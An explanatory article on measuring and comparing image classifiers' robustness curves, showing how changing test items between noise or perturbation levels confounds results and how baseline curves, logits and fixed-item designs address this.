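# Comparing the robustness of neural networks when the test sets differ

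## What a robustness curve measures and what a baseline is

The robustness of a neural network is its ability to keep giving correct answers when its inputs are disturbed. The disturbance may be sensor noise or blur in a photograph, or a change an attacker designed to cause a mistake. Researchers usually measure robustness by disturbing a set of test inputs by increasing amounts and recording the network's accuracy (the share of its answers that are correct) at each amount. A robustness curve plots accuracy against the strength of the disturbance. They compare these curves to decide whether one training method produces a more robust network than another.

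Suppose a researcher trains two networks to name the object in a photograph, one on clean photographs and the other on photographs with random noise in the pixels. The researcher tests both at five noise levels, with a new batch of 500 photographs at each level. Both accuracy curves fall over the first three levels and then rise at the fourth. The fourth batch probably happened to contain easier photographs, since extra noise is unlikely to make photographs easier to recognise, but the two curves alone are not enough to confirm this. Differences between batches could also have contributed to every other change between levels, including the expected falls.

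Fresh images can be useful when testing people, because someone who has just seen a clear picture of a boat may recognise the same boat under heavy noise, which would spoil the measurement. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with networks on twelve kinds of image distortion, and no observer saw any image more than once in an experiment. Its noise experiment used 16 object categories and eight noise levels. Each person saw ten images per category at each level, so each point on that person's curve was based on 160 images. An ordinary trained network retains nothing from one test image to the next, so tests of networks alone can reuse their images, and often do. For instance, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports accuracy under random noise on all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard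 collection of small photographs in ten classes, at every noise level, and averages three draws of the noise for each point.

### Items, levels and accuracy

An item is one test example with its correct answer, such as a photograph and the label "boat". A test set, T, is a collection of items. A level, s, is one value of perturbation strength, which is plotted on the horizontal axis of the curve, and s = 0 means no perturbation. A training regime, r, is the data, the augmentation (altered copies of training examples) and the procedure used to train the network.

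The accuracy of a network depends on the regime r it comes from, the perturbation strength s and the set of test items T, so we write it as A(r, s, T). The robustness curve of regime r is the graph of A(r, s, T) against s. If the tester changes the items with the strength, the graph shows A(r, s, T_s), where T_s is the set of items used at strength s. Neighbouring points then differ in both strength and items.

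In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10. They varied the share of noisy training images from none to all, with ten runs for each share. In their strongest salt-and-pepper condition, random black and white dots replace a fifth of the pixels. On test images with this noise, the network trained only on clean images reached about 25% accuracy, compared with about 91% when 10 to 20% of the training images were noisy. On clean test images, these networks scored roughly 91 to 92%. All the tests used the same 10,000 photographs, with or without added noise, so a difference in test items cannot explain the gap of some 66 percentage points under noise.

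A robustness curve also measures robustness to only one kind of perturbation. Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on salt-and-pepper noise and tested it on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount. The two kinds of noise look very similar to people, but the network's accuracy was close to chance, which is 6.25% with 16 categories.

### Random noise and worst-case perturbation

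The experiments above measure average accuracy under random corruption. The tester draws noise of a given strength without regard to the network and measures the fraction of items the network answers correctly, ideally averaged over several draws of the noise.

Worst-case accuracy is a much stricter measure. It counts an item as correct only if an adversary cannot cause a wrong answer with any perturbation up to a maximum size ε. Size is usually measured by a norm, such as the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm) or the straight-line distance between the original and altered images (the ℓ2 norm). *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) expresses the corresponding training objective as the average, over examples, of the largest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause.

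The same network can seem robust by one of the two measures and vulnerable by the other. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) noted in *Robustness of classifiers* that classifiers vulnerable to worst-case perturbations had turned out to be relatively robust to random noise. An adversary searches for the one direction that causes an error, and random noise rarely points that way.

### The adversarial robustness curve

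For worst-case perturbations the curve has a formal definition. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed plotting the following quantity against ε, for a classifier f and a data point x with correct label y:

R(ε) = P(there is an x′ within distance ε of x such that f(x′) ≠ y)

R(ε) is an error rate, so it rises where an accuracy curve falls, and the worst-case accuracy is 1 − R(ε). At ε = 0 the only permitted x′ is x itself, so R(0) is the ordinary error rate.

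Geometrically, a classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one or more for each label, and the borders between them form its decision boundary. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) describes the robustness curve as capturing the distribution of shortest distances from the data points to this boundary. For a correctly classified point, this is the distance to the nearest input that the classifier labels wrongly, and a misclassified point has distance zero. R(ε), the share of points whose distance is at most ε, is the cumulative distribution function of these distances.

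Göpfert and colleagues also define a margin curve, which only measures whether a perturbation changes the classifier's answer, right or wrong. A margin curve always starts at zero, so it doesn't measure ordinary errors. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) uses an older summary, the average size of the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. This average equals the area between the margin curve and the line at 1, so margin curves with quite different shapes can have the same average.

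The shape of a robustness curve matters, as a toy example from Risse and colleagues shows. Two classifiers, one with a smooth blue boundary and one with a squiggly orange boundary, both separate a small data set perfectly. Half of the points lie within ε of the blue boundary, and the other half more than 2ε away from it. All of the points lie between ε and 2ε from the orange boundary. At a threshold of ε, the blue classifier therefore has a worst-case accuracy of 50% and the orange classifier 100%. At 2ε, blue still has 50%, but orange has 0%. A researcher who reports only one threshold can make either classifier look far more robust.

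Nor is this only a curiosity of constructed data. Risse and colleagues tested published CIFAR-10 networks under several ℓ∞ limits. Converted from error rates to accuracies, three of their results are:

| Training regime | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Training with a robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |

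Adversarial training, which trains the network on worst-case perturbed inputs, does better at the smallest limit and worse at the other two. The paper also proves that, for any two separate finite sets of thresholds, some data distribution and pair of classifiers exist for which one classifier is more robust at every threshold in the first set and the other is more robust at every threshold in the second. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) found that 17 defences on CIFAR-10 moved by at least five places in an ℓ2 ranking when the limit changed. All of these crossings occur with the same items at every level, so crossing curves alone are not evidence of a faulty test.

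### Why the adversarial curve cannot improve with strength

On a fixed set of items, worst-case accuracy never rises as ε grows. Suppose a perturbation of size 1/255 makes a network misclassify a photograph. An adversary with a limit of 4/255 can use the same perturbation, so the photograph counts as an error there too. Scionis and colleagues write the accuracy as the share of items in a data set whose smallest successful perturbation is larger than ε, so an item that becomes incorrect as ε increases stays incorrect.

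The argument holds only if every point on the curve is measured on the same items. If the count at 4/255 uses different photographs from the count at 1/255, the photographs used at 4/255 may lie further from the decision boundary. The curve can then rise even though no photograph has become easier to classify.

Researchers usually can't compute the exact smallest perturbation that makes a large network err, so they run attacks, which are algorithms that search for such perturbations. An attack may miss the smallest one, which makes the measured accuracy too high. If the search does worse with a larger limit than with a smaller one, the measured curve can rise even when the items are fixed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore advises evaluators to verify that a larger limit increases the attack's success rate, and the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*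 (2020) treats a decrease as a sign that the attack algorithm is probably flawed. This check works best when the items stay the same. If they change along with the limit, the success rate could fall because the new items are easier to classify, or rise because they are harder, even though the attack is flawed.

With random noise, accuracy is not guaranteed to fall or stay level as the noise increases. An adversary with a limit of ε can always leave an image unchanged, but a test at a positive noise level never uses the clean image. A network trained only on noisy images might well do better with a little noise than with none. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, similarly expect a network's error to fluctuate around its noiseless value when the noise is small. A bump in a random-noise curve is therefore a reason to check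 the test items, but it does not prove that they caused the bump.

Levene and Harris use the term "robustness curve" somewhat differently. Their curves show an upper bound that the error stays below with 95% probability, divided by the error without noise, so every curve in principle starts at 1. They compare five data sets, with one network for each, rather than training regimes. Their overall index also removes the vertical scale of the curves, so it measures something different from the noise level at which the error bound doubles, and the two can disagree even when the arithmetic is correct. The cancer-mortality data set ranks as the most robust, although its bound doubles at a noise level of about 0.05, the earliest of the five. The heart-disease data set ranks fourth, although its bound never quite doubles.

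### Three meanings of "baseline"

"Baseline" can refer to a network, to a number or to a curve, and confusion between them is easy.

Researchers train the control network in the ordinary way and compare other training regimes against it. In the table above, it is the network from standard training. It has its own complete robustness curve, and "more robust than the baseline" normally means more robust than this network.

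Baseline accuracy, A(r, 0, T), is a network's accuracy on a set of items without perturbation. Many papers call it clean accuracy. Levene and Harris use "baseline" in this sense when they call the error without noise the "baseline MSE" (mean squared error). Every network in a comparison has a baseline accuracy, including the control network.

The baseline curve is A(r, 0, T_s) plotted against s. To obtain it, the tester measures the network's accuracy on the items that belong to each level s, without perturbing them.

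If the items are fixed, T_s is the same set T at every level s, so the baseline curve is A(r, 0, T) throughout and is therefore flat. It may vary slightly if the network uses random numbers while it runs. Any real slope or bump in a baseline curve comes from the items, because nothing else changes from level to level.

Differences between test items can shift accuracy by several points. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues report the accuracy on each CIFAR-10 class of a network trained on clean images, and it ranges from 83.7% for cats to 96.5% for cars. The average is 95.4% for the four vehicle classes and 91.2% for the six animal classes. If a tester used vehicles at a low noise level and animals at a high one, this network's baseline curve would drop by about four points between the two levels, even with no noise added. On the robustness curve, those four points would look like damage from noise.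 Separating the effect of the items from the effect of the perturbation requires a baseline curve or a crossed design, in which every network is tested on every item at every level.

A baseline curve describes only one network. A batch that is hard for the network trained on clean images may be easier for the one trained on noisy images, so a careful tester measures a baseline curve for each.

### Logits

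Percentages are an awkward scale for comparing networks whose baseline accuracies differ. A common alternative is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

An accuracy of 80% means odds of four correct answers to one wrong answer, and ln 4 is 1.39. An accuracy of 50% has a logit of 0, and lower accuracies have negative logits. (In machine learning the word also refers to the raw scores that a classifier computes for each label, which is a separate use.)

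The same change in logits produces different changes in percentage points, depending on the starting accuracy. Adding 1 to the logit always multiplies the odds by about 2.72. This raises an accuracy of 50% to 73.1%, a gain of 23.1 points. From 80% the gain is 11.6 points, to 91.6%, and from 95% it is 3.1 points, to 98.1%. The gains shrink because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and a network at 95% has few errors left to remove. At exactly 0% or 100% the logit is infinite, so the standard network's 0% at 8/255 in the table above has no usable value on this scale.

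The difference between the scales matters because training regimes often change baseline accuracy. *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, for example, describes the loss of ordinary accuracy under adversarial training as well known. If two networks have baseline accuracies of 80% and 95%, and a harder batch of items lowers the logit of each network's accuracy by 1, the first network's accuracy falls by 20.5 points to 59.5%, and the second's falls by 7.5 points to 87.5%.

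## How different test items at each level change the curve

When the test items differ from level to level, a tester can separate the items' effect on a single network's curve from the damage the perturbation does by taking one extra measurement per level.

Take a network from regime r, with items T_0 at level 0 and items T_s at level s. Between these levels the curve falls by A(r, 0, T_0) − A(r, s, T_s). The extra measurement is the baseline accuracy on the items of level s, A(r, 0, T_s). Subtracting this quantity and adding it back leaves the total unchanged:

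A(r, 0, T_0) − A(r, s, T_s) = [A(r, 0, T_0) − A(r, 0, T_s)] + [A(r, 0, T_s) − A(r, s, T_s)]

The first bracket is the composition effect. It compares two sets of unperturbed items, so it can only come from the change of items. The second bracket is the perturbation effect, the accuracy the network loses when the tester perturbs the items in T_s.

Suppose a tester measures one network at three levels, with new items at each:

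| Level | Baseline accuracy | Measured accuracy | Fall from level 0 | Composition effect | Perturbation effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 84% | 80% | 10 points | 6 points | 4 points |
| 2 | 90% | 74% | 16 points | 0 | 16 points |

The perturbation effects are a loss of 4 points by level 1 and a further 12 by level 2. Subtracting the total loss at each level from 90% gives a curve of 90, 86 and 74%, which steepens after level 1. The measured curve instead falls by 10 points and then by another 6, so the first increase in noise seems to do the most harm.

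A composition effect can also hide damage. The items at level 2 are easier than those at level 1, which raises baseline accuracy by 6 points and hides half of the 12-point drop caused by the stronger noise. If baseline accuracy at level 2 had been 97%, the same 16-point perturbation effect would have left measured accuracy at 81%, and the curve would have risen between the two levels.

The tester can also make the split in the other order, by perturbing T_0 at strength s first and then changing the items. The two orders give the same result only if the perturbation lowers the network's score by the same number of points on both sets. The choice rarely matters in practice, because a tester who can perturb T_0 at every strength already has a robustness curve with fixed items and doesn't need the split.

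### Chance differences between sets

Two test sets can differ in difficulty by chance or because of a flaw in how the tester chose them. Brown, Curtis and Goodwin (2021) draw this distinction in *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness*, which advises the US Department of Defense. Measured performance fluctuates from one set to the next when the sets are small, and it is biased away from the true value when they lack diversity. Adding more items of the same kind reduces the fluctuation but not the bias.

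The size of the fluctuation follows from the binomial distribution, which describes the number of correct answers when each randomly drawn item has the same probability p of a correct answer. For n items, the standard error of the accuracy, meaning its typical distance from p, is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The difference between two independent sets of the same size has a standard error √2 times as large, and 1.96 times that figure gives a 95% margin. At an accuracy of 90% the values are:

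| Items per level | Standard error of one set | 95% margin for the difference between two sets |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 2.4 points | 6.6 points |
| 500 | 1.3 points | 3.7 points |
| 10,000 | 0.3 points | 0.8 points |
| 50,000 | 0.13 points | 0.4 points |

Chance alone could therefore explain the 6-point dip in baseline accuracy in the example above if each level had 160 items, but not if it had 50,000. The margin is wider in the middle of the scale, reaching 11 points at 50% accuracy for sets of 160. The gap that chance produces between the highest and lowest scores also tends to grow with the number of levels. If a tester draws eight sets of 160 items from one pool and the network's true accuracy is 90%, its highest and lowest scores will differ by nearly 7 points on average.

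Geirhos and colleagues used 160 images per level in their noise experiment and drew a separate random selection for each participant, so that a batch that happened to be easy would not affect everyone. They also ran each network on seven different selections of the same size and reported the range of results. Together the seven runs cover 1,120 images per level, which reduces the standard error at 90% accuracy to 0.9 points.

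The simple formula for the margins above relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages over many items approximately follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using it for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. For 144 correct answers out of 160, the formula gives a 95% interval of 85.4 to 94.6%, while Wilson's interval, a standard alternative, runs from 84.4 to 93.8%. The two intervals differ little at this accuracy, but they differ more near 0 and 100%.

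Dependence between items is a bigger problem. A network that fails on one frame of a video will probably fail on the rest, so ten frames provide less information than ten independent photographs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that, on two popular tests of language models, standard errors that allow for such clusters could be over three times as large as simple ones. A threefold increase would leave 160 items with the precision of about 18 independent ones. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing language models, researchers still mostly report scores without error bars.

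### Systematic differences between sets

A larger sample doesn't help when the tester's procedure makes the items at one level harder than those at another.

The simplest case is a difference in the mix of classes between levels, since some classes are harder to recognise than others. Geirhos and colleagues kept the mix constant by using equally many images from each category at every noise level. This balances only the categories the tester counts. Their images came from ImageNet, a large photograph collection that distinguishes over a hundred breeds of dog, so two sets with ten dogs each may contain quite different breeds. Random selection evens out the breeds on average, but any particular set may still be uneven.

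Images with the same labels can differ in difficulty if they come from different sources. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) took 949 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes but uses photographs from ImageNet. A network's accuracy on one set predicted its accuracy on the other very well, but the two were not equal. If a tester ran out of CIFAR-10 images and used CINIC-10 for the remaining levels, the curve would jump at the switch.

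Image preparation can have the same effect. In their early experiments, Geirhos and colleagues gave the networks only the central 224 × 224 pixels of each 256 × 256 image, which can cut off the edges of an object. Later they shrank the whole image instead. They also stopped saving images as JPEG files, which discard some detail, after finding that people scored 2.68 points higher on the contrast test with lossless files. They made these changes between experiments, so the levels within each experiment remained comparable.

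Label errors lower the measured accuracy because correct recognitions are scored as errors. Suppose a network recognises 95% of objects, and a wrong label always turns a correct recognition into an error. If 2% of the labels are wrong at one level and 8% at another, the measured accuracies are 93.1% and 87.4%, a composition effect of 5.7 points. If noise reduces the share of objects the network recognises to 50%, the same label errors produce a gap of 3 points.

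Some items drop out at the stronger levels because the perturbation can't be applied to them. A tester who misspells ten words in each question, for example, must leave out questions with fewer than ten words. If half of the questions are that short, and the network answers 95% of the short ones and 80% of the long ones correctly without misspellings, its baseline accuracy is 87.5% on the full set but 80% on the questions that remain. Measured accuracy at the strongest level would then be 7.5 points below the full-set baseline even if the misspellings had no effect.

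With images, the problem arises at the limits of brightness. Noise can't make a white pixel brighter, so software clips the value at the maximum and the image receives less noise than intended. Discarding the clipped images would remove the brightest and darkest ones from the strong noise levels only. Geirhos and colleagues instead reduced the contrast of every image to 30% before adding noise, which avoided clipping at all but the two strongest levels. At the strongest level, clipping affected 44.4% of pixels, but they kept the images. They excluded unusually bright and dark photographs, about 5% of the total, before adding any noise, so every level drew on the same pool.

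### The ImageNet-V2 dispute

Even careful collection can produce a large composition effect, as a new test set for ImageNet showed. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues asked whether years of tuning on the same test images had inflated the reported accuracies. The original test set, usually called the validation set, has 50,000 images in 1,000 classes. The researchers collected 10,000 new images, now known as ImageNet-V2, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could.

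The researchers collected candidate images from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that the makers of ImageNet had used, and from a similar period to the original images. At least ten workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw each candidate in a grid of 48 images and selected those that showed a given class. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who selected it. The workers also judged a sample of the original images, so the researchers could pick ten new images per class with a similar spread of selection frequencies.

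Every network was less accurate on the new images, mostly by 11 to 14 percentage points. The widely used ResNet-152 fell from 78.3% to 67.0%, and the older AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. The new images were unperturbed, and chance could not explain the drop, since the 95% margin of error for 10,000 images is at most 1 point.

Tuning on the original test set was also an unlikely explanation. Each point of improvement on that set came with about 1.1 points on the new one, whereas the gains should have shrunk on new images if later networks owed their higher scores to tuning. Recht and colleagues acknowledged that this pattern could not rule out a loss from tuning that was the same for every network.

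They suspected small differences in how people had judged the images, and built two more test sets from the same Flickr candidates to see how much selection mattered. The changes in average accuracy, compared with the original set, were:

| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Selected by at least 70% of workers | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
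| Highest selection frequency in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The researchers had checked all three sets by hand and removed wrongly labelled images. If a tester used the sets as successive levels of a robustness curve, starting with the easiest, accuracy would fall by about 14 points without any perturbation. That is roughly the full range of accuracy among the study's convolutional networks newer than AlexNet.

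The new images were harder even though the matched set had an average selection frequency of 0.73, slightly above the 0.71 of the original images. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced much of this discrepancy to noise in the selection frequencies. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how many people in general would select an image. The makers of ImageNet had already filtered out poor images, whereas the Flickr pool still contained many. A Flickr image that scored 0.75 was therefore more likely than an ImageNet image with the same score to have scored above its true selection frequency by chance.

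They compared this to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of rigged coins that always land heads. After ten flips of every coin, a few fair ones will have landed heads each time and look identical to the rigged ones. Ten more flips would show that most of these coins are fair.

A simple model shows how slowly extra workers remove the bias. Engstrom and colleagues assumed that true selection frequencies follow a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution in the original set and a Beta(α, β) distribution, which has a lower average, in the Flickr pool. (Beta distributions are a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1.) If n workers judge each image, the matched set is a mixture in which the original distribution has the weight

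n / (n + α + β)

and the Flickr distribution has the rest. With α = β = 2 and ten workers, 29% of the matched set is in effect an unfiltered draw from Flickr. With 40 workers the share is still 9%.

Engstrom and colleagues then asked 40 workers to judge each image again. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new images were less recognisable. They then estimated what the networks would have scored on new images with the same selection frequencies as the original set. The gap fell from 11.7 to 5.7 points when they used the measured frequencies without further correction. The jackknife, a standard correction for the remaining noise, reduced it to 4.6 points, and a statistical model of the true frequencies reduced it to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. By the last estimate, unequal selection frequencies account for about 70% of the drop.

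The second round of judging used better-paid and more strictly screened workers, which might have changed the results. However, the bias also appears in the original workers' answers. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five of the original judgements per image instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points, as their explanation predicts. This is good evidence that the bias is real, but its exact size is less certain because the estimate of 3.6 points depends on the statistical model. Differences between individual workers, which the model leaves out, might explain some of the remaining gap.

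Both teams thought the new images were harder for the networks. They disagree about how much of the drop remains once the images are equally recognisable to people, and therefore how much it reveals about the networks' ability to generalise. This matters little for a robustness curve, because harder images lower the curve whatever made them hard.

Later work proposed another cause. Many photographs show several objects, but each has only one label in ImageNet. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) relabelled ImageNet-V2 and found that networks consistently scored higher on images with a single valid label. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) then compared 315 networks on both test sets. About 48% of the new images had more than one valid label, compared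 with 16% of the original ones. Under the usual scoring, the networks lost 6 to 14 points on the new set. When any valid label counted as correct, they lost 0 to 11 points, and 78 networks lost less than 1 point.

The labels for the two sets came from different annotation projects, so some of the contrast between 48% and 16% may reflect how generously each project added labels. An earlier count, which Anzaku and colleagues cite, found 34.4% and 30.0% in samples of 1,000 images from each set. Anzaku and colleagues also score models on finding all the valid labels in an image, and the gap on that score is at most 6 points. The score groups images by their number of labels and weights each group equally, regardless of size, so this gap isn't directly comparable with the original 11.7 points. Some difference between the test sets remained even among images with the same number of labels.

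### Checking the items without perturbation

A tester can detect a composition effect, without knowing its cause, by plotting each network's baseline curve beside its robustness curve. For two networks and eight levels, one of which is already unperturbed, this takes 14 extra measurements and no new images.

The unperturbed items need the same preparation as the perturbed ones. In the noise experiment of Geirhos and colleagues, for example, the right baseline is greyscale images at 30% contrast with no noise. If the baseline were the original colour photographs, the measured effect of noise would include any accuracy lost by removing colour and reducing contrast.

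A 6-point dip in the baseline curve is within the 6.6-point margin of error for sets of 160 items, so it is weak evidence that the tester's procedure tends to select hard items, and a new batch might show no dip. The tester should still take the dip into account, even if chance produced it, because the network did get more of this batch's clean images wrong, which lowered this curve. The perturbation effect compares the same items with and without noise, so its margin of error requires a paired calculation.

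Changing the test items can affect the robustness curve even when the baseline curve is flat, because items that are equally easy when clean may differ in how badly noise affects them. For example, a network might score 90% on two sets of clean photographs, one with large objects that fill the frame and the other with small, distant ones. Strong noise might reduce its accuracy to 80% on the large objects and 60% on the small ones. Whichever set the tester uses at that noise level, the baseline curve stays at 90% and the composition effect is zero, but the perturbation effect is 10 points for the large objects and 30 points for the small ones.

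With worst-case perturbations, the hidden difference between test sets is how far their items lie from the decision boundary. A network might classify two sets perfectly without perturbations, with every item 0.5ε from the boundary in one set and 1.5ε in the other. If perturbations can be as large as ε, its worst-case accuracy is then 0% on the first set and 100% on the second.

Differences in the mix of classes between levels can cause the same problem with random noise. Geirhos and colleagues found that under strong uniform noise, ResNet-152 answered "bottle" for almost every image. With 16 equally common categories, always answering "bottle" gives an accuracy of about 6%. If half of the images at the strongest level were bottles, the accuracy would be about 50%, and the baseline curve would not reveal the difference in class mix as long as clean bottles were about as easy to recognise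 as other objects. To find such differences, a tester has to perturb items from different levels at the same strength and compare the results.

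## When the error cancels between two networks, and when it does not

Most robustness studies compare two or more networks, and it is tempting to think that such comparisons are immune to changes of items. The argument runs as follows:

1. Both networks see the same items at each level.
2. Harder items lower both networks' accuracy by the same number of points.
3. The gap between the two curves therefore doesn't depend on which items the tester uses.

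Testing both networks on the same items makes the comparison fair at any one level. If one network scores 74% and the other 66% on the same noisy photographs, the first is more accurate on those photographs, however hard they are. But a comparison of slopes, meaning how much accuracy each network loses between two levels, involves two batches of items. If one batch is harder, the comparison is fair only if the harder items reduce both networks' accuracy equally, and sharing the items does not guarantee that.

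If C is a network's composition effect and P its perturbation effect, the gap between the curves (network 1's accuracy minus network 2's) changes between level 0 and level s by

(C₂ − C₁) + (P₂ − P₁)

The items drop out only if C₁ = C₂.

A similar argument is sound when the test items stay the same. *Humains-Junior* (2025), which tests how accurately language models answer questions about a given document, compares each model with its own baseline on identical questions. Every composition effect is then zero, so the comparison does not depend on errors cancelling.

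### Harder items without any perturbation

Suppose network 1 scores 95% on a batch of clean photographs and network 2 scores 80%. A second batch, also clean, is 1.2 logits harder for both:

| | First batch | Second batch | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 95% | 85.1% | 9.9 points |
| Network 2 | 80% | 54.6% | 25.4 points |
| Gap | 15 points | 30.5 points | |

If the tester used these batches for two neighbouring noise levels, and the noise had no effect on either network, the curves would still show network 2 losing over twice as much accuracy as network 1. A reader would then call network 2 less robust.

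Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how this can happen. Each network has a skill k and each item a difficulty d, and the probability of a correct answer is Φ(k − d), where Φ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. If the difficulties in a batch follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, the network's accuracy is

Φ((k − m) / √(v + 1))

A harder batch has a larger m, which lowers the quantity in the outer brackets by the same amount for every network. As with logits, the same shift lowers an accurate network's score by fewer percentage points. Inverting Φ gives the probit scale, which closely resembles the logit scale. Every network loses the same amount on the probit scale, but only if the two batches have the same variance. The researchers present the model as an illustration, not as the true explanation of their results.

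Their measurements on CIFAR-10 fit the pattern well. They collected 2,000 new images for that data set too. Accuracy fell from 95.9% on the original images to 89.7% on the new ones for a modern network, a wide ResNet, and from 88.5% to 77.5% for an early convolutional network. The older network lost 11.0 points and the newer one 6.2. In logits, the older network lost 0.80 and the newer one 0.99, a difference within the margin of error for 2,000 images. Across all the networks they tested, each point of difference in accuracy between two networks on the original images became about 1.7 points on the new ones.

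The error is smaller on ImageNet, where the corresponding figure was only 1.1. A 10-point gap between two networks would grow to about 11 points, so a tester who assumed that the composition effects cancelled would be off by about 1 point.

### Slopes depend on the scale

Psychologists had the same problem when they compared how quickly people forget under different conditions. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, pointed out that the share of correct answers measures the information in memory only indirectly. More information gives more correct answers, but researchers usually don't know the exact relation. He took a set of results in which accuracy fell faster in one condition than in the other, and tried four possible relations between accuracy and information. Under two of them, information also declined faster in that condition. Under another it declined equally fast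 in both, and under the last it declined more slowly.

Statisticians call a difference in slopes an interaction, because the effect of one factor (here the level) depends on another (the network). Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) give an everyday example in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*. On a 100 km journey, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but going from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14, so equal gains in speed give unequal savings in time. An interaction is removable if some increasing transformation of the scale makes the slopes equal. If the curves cross, the interaction is not removable, because an increasing transformation never changes which of two scores is higher.

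For two networks at two levels, comparing the interaction with the two main effects shows whether a change of scale can remove it. Garcia Marques and colleagues (2014) showed that the smallest of these three effects is always uninterpretable. In the example above, the average gap between the networks is 22.7 points and the average fall between the batches is 17.6 points. The interaction, half the difference between the two falls, is 7.7 points. It is the smallest, so a change of scale can remove it, as the logit does.

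Changing the scale can alter a comparison even when every network sees the same images throughout. Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, tested 1,174 networks on ImageNet images with and without Gaussian noise, and used the change in a network's rank as their measure of robustness. Two of their vision transformers, networks that process an image as a grid of patches, compare as follows:

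| | Larger network | Smaller network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without noise | 87.1% | 74.9% |
| Accuracy with noise | 76.2% | 58.4% |
| Loss in points | 10.9 | 16.5 |
| Loss in logits | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Change in rank | down 2 places | up 506 places |

The larger network is more robust in percentage points, the two are about equal in logits, and the smaller one is far more robust by rank. (The larger network started in 59th place, so it could have risen by at most 58 places.)

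The result is clearer for another pair in the same study, two versions of a small vision transformer that take in images of different sizes. Accuracy fell from 78.8% to 59.2% for the 224-pixel version and from 81.1% to 56.6% for the 384-pixel version. The version that was more accurate on the first test set was less accurate on the second, so no increasing transformation of accuracy can remove the difference in their slopes.

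Percentage points are still reasonable for someone who wants to know how many extra mistakes a network will make in fog. The problem with the 95% and 80% networks exists whether or not the logit is the "true" scale of robustness, because the extra mistakes came from harder photographs and would have occurred even in clear weather.

One remedy is to compare only networks of similar baseline accuracy. *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks* (2019) argues that only such comparisons are fair. One of its CIFAR-10 comparisons includes only networks whose clean accuracy is at most 0.39 points below the ordinary network's. If two networks start with equal accuracy and a harder batch lowers both logits equally, their composition effects are also equal in percentage points.

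### Items that are harder for only one network

Equal accuracy on one test set doesn't guarantee equal accuracy on another. Miller and colleagues trained networks to detect tumours in tissue images from several hospitals, then tested them on images from another. Networks that scored 95% on images from the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on images from the new one. Because these networks had the same accuracy on the first test and different accuracies on the second, no change of scale can make their drops in accuracy equal.

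Such differences can reverse the ranking of two slopes. Suppose noise costs a control network 16 points and a noise-trained network 10 points, whether the photographs show trucks or cats. The control network recognises both classes equally well, but the noise-trained network is much worse at cats. Three quarters of the items at level 0 are trucks, and three quarters of the items at level 1 are cats:

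| | Control network | Noise-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks, clean | 90% | 94% |
| Trucks, noisy | 74% | 84% |
| Cats, clean | 90% | 70% |
| Cats, noisy | 74% | 60% |
| Level 0, measured (clean, mostly trucks) | 90% | 88% |
| Level 1, baseline (clean, mostly cats) | 90% | 76% |
| Level 1, measured (noisy, mostly cats) | 74% | 66% |

The measured curves fall by 16 points for the control network and 22 for the noise-trained one, so the noise-trained network appears less robust when it is actually more robust. Measuring the losses in logits gives the same wrong ranking, with 1.15 for the control network and 1.33 for the noise-trained one. Without noise, changing the items would lower the noise-trained network's performance by 0.84 logits and leave the control network's unchanged, so the tester can't correct both curves by the same amount.

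Training methods affect some classes more than others. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) examined Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images, using a ResNet-18 and the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The change in accuracy, averaged over five training runs with different random seeds, clearly varied from class to class. For some classes, it also varied widely between runs, so a single pair of trained networks may differ on a class partly by chance. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) compares the gap between a network's best and worst classes with and without augmentation, and proposes a training method that widens this gap less.

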